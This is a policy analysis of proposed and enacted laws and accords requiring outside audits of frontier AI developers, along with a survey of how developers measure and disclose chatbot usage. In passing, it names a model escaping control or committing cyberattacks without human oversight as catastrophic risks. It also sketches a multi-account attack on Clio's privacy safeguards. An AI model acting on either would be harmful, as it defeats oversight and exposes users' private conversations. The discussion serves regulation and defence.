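*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA's rules require members from outside the industry to outnumber industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the outsiders' interests can change over time. They also doubt that other countries would accept an American, industry-funded body as an international authority. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious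 target for spies.

Their alternative is to divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This would lower r without requiring a new source of funds for all the work. It would not solve the shortage of evaluators, and someone would still have to decide which institutions qualify.

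### False credibility

A more basic objection is that a weak audit may be worse than none, because it gives people unwarranted confidence. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw. A rigorous auditor passes every sound model and one in ten of the flawed ones, so a model that passes has about a 1.1 percent chance of being flawed. A lenient auditor also passes every sound model, but passes nine in ten of the flawed ones, which raises that chance to 9.1 percent. If both auditors issue the same certificate, a customer who mistakes the lenient auditor for the rigorous one underestimates the risk by a factor of about eight.

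In Gujarat, the regulator knew that the old audits were unreliable and largely ignored them. A hospital or bank buying an AI system may not know enough to do the same. Auditors can help by publishing the scope of their work, the access they had and who paid them, but only if customers read more than the word "certified".

The danger grows if an audit also brings legal benefits, as in some proposals to protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone else worse off. Lawsuits also help expose false reports, so this protection could lower q, the chance that a false report is discovered, and give developers another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

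## Laws, bills and agreements that call for outside audits

No US law yet requires a foundation model developer to undergo an outside audit, but an Illinois law will from January 2028. A bill in Congress would require more thorough audits but cancel the Illinois requirement. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, but they face no penalty if they don't.

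### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets both thresholds, whichever is later.

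The final text from the Illinois General Assembly calls for a compliance audit. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied". The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of models that the developer uses only internally. Because the law doesn't set the thresholds, an auditor could still pass the developer in the earlier example, whose framework required only one written biology test a year.

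The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The law doesn't require the developer to change auditors, and it doesn't expressly prohibit the auditor from selling consulting work to the developer.

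The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The access clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor might be able to argue that these are necessary, but a developer could reply that "materials" doesn't include people. The auditor might therefore confirm that a safety test took place by checking the records, without ever using the model.

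Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report itself, the developer can make the same redactions. The audit clause doesn't entitle anyone in government to the full version, though the attorney general might obtain it in an investigation.

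Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework are both violations, so an auditor's findings could become evidence against the developer. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at the second of their four assurance levels to cost about the same amount.

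Illinois can designate federal rules if they require audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer could then comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules, and breaking those rules would also violate Illinois law.

### California, New York and Virginia

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an audit. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) and the New York law make developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates pushed for outside oversight in both states, but neither final law included it. Developers that break the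 disclosure rules can face penalties, which the attorney general enforces in California (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's basic approach. It argues that legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have some means of checking their claims. But the report concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. The state can read what a developer discloses, but no independent examiner has to confirm it. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

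Newsom signed two further laws on September 9, 2026, both about auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses, and must write procedures for suspending an IVO. In July the bill was still about a new state commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

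The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from a developer that hires it. Developers may still have a reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A weak audit could therefore help a developer in court, though a judge or jury could give it little weight.

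The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and the public can report misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official digests of successive versions, which show that legislators relaxed one safeguard. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could join the company as soon as the audit ends, unless another conflict-of-interest rule prevented it.

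Virginia's HB 797 is weaker still. It orders a study of how to license IVOs and gives developers and auditors no new duties.

### The European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US and international legislation repeatedly include the same few measures, such as requiring developers to write and publish a safety framework and assess their models' risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the usual US threshold, so the Act also covers smaller models. The developer of a model above the EU threshold must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. The Act does not specify whether outsiders do the evaluation.

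The EU's Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, is more specific. Developers can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

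- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for a failed search is sensible because there are so few evaluators. But a developer that offered a low fee, two weeks of access and a veto over publication might attract no applicants, and could then claim the exception.

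The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on these models since August 2, 2026. Developers have an extra year for models they released before August 2025. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that never signed the Code may choose another way to comply with the Act, but it can still be fined for breaching it.

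### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23 with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

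*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and would have had CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous three years.

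A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Spending matters because a developer can train a dangerous model before it has much revenue. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

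#### Two kinds of check

Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, with rules on independence and payment that closely follow the Illinois law. There are two important differences. The auditor would have a right to "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials, which would make it much harder for a developer to refuse an interview. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not pass just by following a very lax one.

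A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO for a continuous adequacy assessment. The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks called for it. After each report:

1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
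3. The IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is good enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary could see the unredacted report and review redactions that seemed too broad. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have withheld from the US government the evidence that METR had to leave out of its published assessment. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, as the engineering colleges re-checked readings in Gujarat.

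The bill requires a developer to respond to the IVO's recommendations but does not clearly require it to carry them out. The developer could face a penalty for refusing access or misrepresenting what it had done. The regulations could go further, because the bill directs the Under Secretary to address when corrective action is mandatory.

#### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to make the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In simplified form, a model passes if

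p × B > q × C

where B is the benefit and p the chance of obtaining it, and C is the damage from a catastrophe and q the chance that the model contributes to it.

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of producing benefits worth $20 billion a year, so pB is $18 billion. Suppose it also has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, C is $100 billion and qC is $1 billion. The model passes, and would keep passing until q reached 18 percent a year, a risk that few people would knowingly accept from a commercial product.

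The test also compares a model's total benefits with its total risks, so a developer can pass it without making inexpensive improvements. In this example, a $10 million filter that halved the risk would prevent an expected $500 million of damage a year. A test of each safeguard's costs and benefits would require the filter, but the bill's definition does not, because the model's benefits already exceed its risks without it.

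The inputs are also very uncertain. One expert might put the annual chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another at 20 percent, and the result would depend on whose estimate was used. The bill does not specify a period, a value for a life or whose benefits count. An IVO would have to propose its methods in its license application, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate, so the two of them would make many of these choices. One merit of the definition is that it makes assessors state their trade-offs.

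#### Licenses and how to lose one

An applicant for an IVO license would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if, among other things, the plan proved misleading, the IVO lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame.

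Under this rule, an IVO that has doubts about a safeguard is safer writing them down than staying silent. But it might also fill its reports with minor warnings so that it could point to one of them later, whatever happened. Regulators could discourage this by checking whether each recommendation was specific enough to act on.

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from claims over catastrophic harm from models it assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without the protection, few small auditors might enter the market, since none could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But an IVO would also have much less reason to fear a lawsuit over a careless report, so the main threat would be losing its license.

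#### Referral within 72 hours

If an IVO decided that a model's poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only if the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order there.

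Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Auditors in Illinois have no comparable way to get a dangerous model stopped. The Secretary could still decline to act on a referral, though, and a risk that was serious but not imminent would not qualify.

#### State laws

The bill would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the sponsors intend otherwise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. AB 1405 might survive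 too, because most of its duties fall on auditors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules.

The bill's preemption would take effect immediately, but its audits would start later. Suppose it became law on January 1, 2027. States would lose their powers that day, while developers would have until January 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. The adequacy assessment has no fixed starting date. A very large developer would have one year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If that happened in October 2027, the first IVO report might not appear until early 2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed a suitable IVO, the duty to hire one would never begin. Khan raised the same concern about OpenAI's proposed federal framework.

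### The White House accord and the testing order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text suggests it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation.

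On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

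Because of the order of these steps, an auditor hired in December would arrive before the company had adopted the standards for the controls that the auditor is supposed to assess. The company might ask the auditor for advice on writing those standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The company could avoid this by hiring someone else for the advice.

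The deadlines still give outsiders a way to check on the companies. In January, anyone can ask each company whom it hired, on what terms, and what they were hired to examine. A company could legally refuse to answer, but it would then be harder to claim that it had kept its promise.

Separately, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which federal agencies could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls the same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The framework gives the government early access but does not require developers to hire independent auditors.

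### One developer under all the rules

Northlake is an invented developer. It had revenue of $4 billion last year. Over three years, it had revenue of $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development. Its newest model passed the 10^26 threshold. It does business in all the places named in the table and has signed both the EU's Code and the White House accord. For comparison, the table includes federal duties that would exist only if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. If it did, the state duties in the first two rows would probably no longer apply.

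| Rule and status | Who examines Northlake | Against what | With what access | What the public sees | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: binding, audits from 2028 | An auditor it chooses, every year | Its own framework and the law's disclosure duties | Materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
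| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act: binding | Nobody has to | No audit criteria | None required | How far outside evaluators took part | Penalties for breaking disclosure rules, none for lacking an auditor |
| California SB 813: voluntary for developers | A designated IVO, if it wants one | Methods the IVO has submitted to the state | Whatever the contract allows | No report on Northlake required | No penalty |
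| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: Act binding, Code voluntary | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Criteria for acceptable systemic risk | Enough access, information and time to test the model | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk | Orders to change or withdraw the model; fines up to 3 percent of turnover |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit: proposed | An auditor it chooses, every year | Its own framework, which must meet federal minimums | Materials, records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
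| FRONTIER Act, IVO: proposed | A licensed IVO it chooses, reporting at least every six months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million a day for refusing to cooperate; possible emergency order |
| White House accord: promised | An external auditor, hired by December 31, 2026 | Its internal controls | Left to the company and the auditor | No publication date or format set | No penalty |

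Suppose Northlake had promised in its framework to test each new model for help with cyberattacks, then released one without that test. An Illinois auditor should discover this from the records, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.025 percent of Northlake's revenue. If the European Commission found that the omission broke the AI Act, it could fine Northlake up to $120 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 90 days could cost Northlake up to $90 million.

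If Northlake ran the test exactly as promised but the test was far too easy, the Illinois auditor would have nothing to report. The IVO would have to consider whether the test was adequate, and the EU's evaluators might notice the problem because they would run their own tests. The accord's auditor would notice only if Northlake had asked for an opinion on the design of its controls as well as on whether staff followed them.

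### The arguments

#### Cost

Outside audits were the part of the Illinois bill that some industry groups disputed, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Fees alone are a weak reason to object. A basic audit at the upper estimate of $600,000 would cost the smallest company covered in Illinois 0.12 percent of its revenue. If Northlake paid $1 million each for one compliance audit and two IVO reports, the $3 million total would be 0.075 percent of its revenue. For a "large" developer that barely meets the federal revenue threshold, with revenue of about $17 million a year, $600,000 would be 3.6 percent of revenue, but that developer also spends more than $300 million a year on AI.

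Staff time and delay may cost more than the fees, especially if a developer has to prepare the same evidence three times, for Illinois, the EU and a federal regulator. SB 813 is meant to limit this duplication by letting auditors reuse reports prepared for similar requirements.

#### State or federal rules

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Obernolte argued that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors warned in their summary of a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State rules do differ, but not by much so far. Levi and colleagues found that California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds, although New York counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure at least 100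 people, or cause comparable damage, while the other two states set the number at 50.

State politicians don't necessarily oppose federal rules; the dispute is about what states give up and when. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom called on the federal government for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the September laws. In a statement from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

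The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, the Democrats within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill blocks state action on fewer subjects, but with no end date. Congress could address much of the objection by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty began. The Illinois law already works roughly like this, because it yields to federal rules once equivalent ones exist.

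#### Only catastrophes

MultiState notes that the three state laws cover only the most severe harms. Under the Illinois law, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot's medical advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate cases, the auditor would not have to investigate them. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same definition.

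State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it was meant to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Victims of ordinary harms can complain or sue, but after a catastrophe it may be too late to put things right. But CDT, whose September survey covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals, points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings. A law with a fixed list of harms can therefore miss one that turns out to be important. From 2029, the Illinois emergency agency must recommend updates to the law each year if it thinks any are necessary, which at least gives it a chance to reconsider the list.

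#### Enough auditors

The laws and proposals handle the shortage of auditors in different ways. The EU's Code excuses a developer that has searched for an auditor and found none. The FRONTIER Act postpones the adequacy assessment until a licensed IVO has room for a client, and requires the Government Accountability Office to report on the market every year. Illinois gives no such relief. MultiState sees an advantage in the Illinois requirement's 2028 start, which leaves about a year and a half from the bill's passage to train people and build organizations.

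A firm deadline gives investors and accounting firms a reason to hire, because they know they will have customers, but it may also lower the quality of the first audits. A general auditing firm with two safety specialists on contract might satisfy the Illinois competence clause, and no agency has to approve the firm in advance. The White House deadlines leave even less time. Six companies gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors from the same small field, and several of the best-known organizations in that field have already worked with some of the six.

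## Records of how people use AI

An audit can show that a developer keeps its promises without showing how many people ask its chatbot for medical advice or how many students use it to write their essays. The developer's usage records contain the best evidence on these questions, and the developer decides how much of it to share.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, with one point for each of 100 items. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new items and only nine unchanged. Companies also cooperated less, and seven prepared reports for the index, half as many as the year before.

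Five of the items concern usage data, such as the amount of use and its distribution across countries. Another seven concern what the index calls impact, already the least transparent area in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The table shows the share of items that some of the companies disclosed.

| Company | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% |
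| Anthropic | 60% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% |
| Google | 0% | 29% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% |

Readers can learn little about effects on people even from the high scores. Six of the seven impact items cover which products use a model and who the customers are, and the other covers an assessment of the model's benefits. A company could therefore earn six points without disclosing whether its model had helped or harmed anyone. Companies also earn credit if they explain that they lack some information and name who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack key information about how those businesses use their models. No company published detailed figures on how much its models were used.

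Developers also test their models for some social harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. The study covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

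The gap between the scores of outside papers and developers' reports probably overstates the difference in care. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside work on each subject, so the papers they found on bias, for example, had studied it, whereas a developer's report could score 0 on every subject it left out. The decline in environmental reporting is harder to discount. The average score on that subject fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. One of the ten people the researchers interviewed from AI developers said the environment had become "a touchy subject". Outsiders can't supply the missing environmental information without the developer's records. The same is true of working conditions, which only 8 percent of the release reports mentioned.

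Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and employment because they depend on how people use a model. To study these effects, researchers need to know what people do with the model.

### How private conversations become statistics

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and families, so a developer can't simply publish its logs. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to summarize them. Suppose a teacher asks Claude to rewrite a letter to parents about a pupil's illness. Clio would handle the conversation in five steps:

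1. Extract attributes. A model reads the conversation and records its topic, under instructions to omit private details. The topic might become "writing a letter from a school". Clio also records attributes such as language and length.
2. Cluster. A program converts each topic into a list of numbers, so that similar topics have similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. Drop small groups. Clio discards a cluster unless it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum.
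4. Summarize. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Check. A model grades each description from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only. Clio removes any cluster whose description reveals something private.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, with broad headings such as "writing" at the top and narrow tasks at the bottom. In one example, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

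Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to classify because they can change topic partway through.

In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Clio produced no clusters that contained private data. But with a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, 5,000 conversations can form at most 100 clusters, and by the rule of three, 100 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent. The audit also doesn't show what would happen in a deliberate attack. Someone who knew roughly what a person had asked could open dozens of accounts and start similar conversations, so that the person's own conversation fell into a cluster that met the minimum size. The minimum would then offer no protection, though later steps might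 still remove the private details.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues labeled messages using categories they had chosen in advance. They used five classifiers, each a language model with written instructions. One classifier had 333 categories, adapted from a US government list of work activities. According to Harvard, the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, and nobody on the research team saw what users had written.

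Fixed categories are better for following trends, because a category such as "work" keeps the same definition from month to month. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to more than 70 percent a year later. Clustering could split or merge topics between runs, which would make such a comparison unreliable. But clustering can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and banned them.

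The result can also depend on whether a study counts conversations or messages. Suppose nine people each send a chatbot one question on other subjects, and a tenth sends it 21 messages about a computer program in a single conversation. Programming is then 10 percent of conversations but 70 percent of messages. Anthropic usually counts conversations and OpenAI's paper counts messages, so readers can't compare their percentages directly.

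Rare uses are the hardest to count. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. It reported that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations, and broke its election rules in about 0.002 percent. Even if the whole sample was American, those shares represent only 25 conversations and 5. Let π be the true share, s the proportion of real cases that the classifier catches, and f the proportion of other conversations that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is then

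πs + (1 − π)f

If f were 0.1 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 250 conversations, ten times as many as the 25. Anthropic's low figure implies that f was much smaller. But even if f were 0.005 percent, about half of the 25 would be mistakes.

### Adding noise to protect people

Statistics about a large group of users can still reveal what one of them asked. Suppose a developer reports that 1,000 users in a city asked about a rare disease, then reports 999 after one of them deletes their account. Anyone who knows who left can work out that this person had asked about the disease.

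Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published number. A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether a particular person is in the data.

If each person counts once, one person can change the count by at most 1. The developer can then add noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of a value x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale of the noise. Moving the count by 1 changes the density by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so setting b = 1/ε gives the required limit of e^ε. With ε = 0.5, b is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is 2√2, or about 2.8.

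The noise changes a count by no more than 6 about 95 percent of the time. A true count of 1,000 for a common use of Claude would usually appear as 994 to 1,006, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. But a true count of five election violations could easily appear as anything from −1 to 11, which would make the figure useless.

The guarantee weakens with each release, because the values of ε add up. After 12 monthly counts with ε = 0.5 each, the guarantee for the year is only ε = 6, and e^6 is about 400. The developer also has to limit how much one person can contribute. If a heavy user could add 20 to a count, the noise would have to be 20 times as large.

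Tamkin and colleagues say that such formal guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions. A developer could still add noise to the counts and protect the descriptions in other ways.

### What the newest releases measure

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, with an emphasis on work. The March 2026 edition used a sample of conversations from about a week in February (Anthropic, 2026). The June edition used continuous sampling, which showed how misleading a single week can be (Anthropic, 2026). Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends.

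The June edition also classifies the outputs of conversations. Explanations were the most common, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, where Claude works more independently.

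Anthropic linked these records to survey answers from about 9,700 users. Those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job prospects. Enthusiasm for AI could explain both, and Anthropic acknowledges it can't rule this out. The respondents were also very unrepresentative of workers in general. About 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women.

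OpenAI's 2025 paper covers many more people, since about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by that July. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes how the paper classifies messages by purpose. People asked for information or advice in 49 percent of messages, wanted ChatGPT to perform a task in 40 percent, and expressed themselves in 11 percent.

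*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, classifies the user's goal separately from the activity the AI performs. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI is teaching. Counting only the goal would wrongly suggest that the AI did the repair.

### What the records leave out

Each developer sees only its own users, and use differs between products. In 2024, web and mobile app development alone accounted for more than 10 percent of a sample of Claude conversations, while Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small part of ChatGPT use. If students stop asking ChatGPT about their essays, OpenAI can't tell whether they have given up on AI or switched to Claude. United Nations University notes that the ChatGPT study excluded business and education accounts, people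 under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in. The study therefore misses much of the use in offices and schools, where many of the effects on society may occur.

The developer also defines the categories. If someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic's index counts this as automation. Another researcher might call it collaboration, which would change the measured share of each even though people used Claude in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data, even when the public would benefit, because rivals could learn about the developers' customers.

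Outsiders can't repeat these analyses because they don't have the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot that partly addressed this problem. Three outside groups designed their own studies for Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the aggregated results. The appendix lists the groups as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, which also assesses Anthropic's risks.

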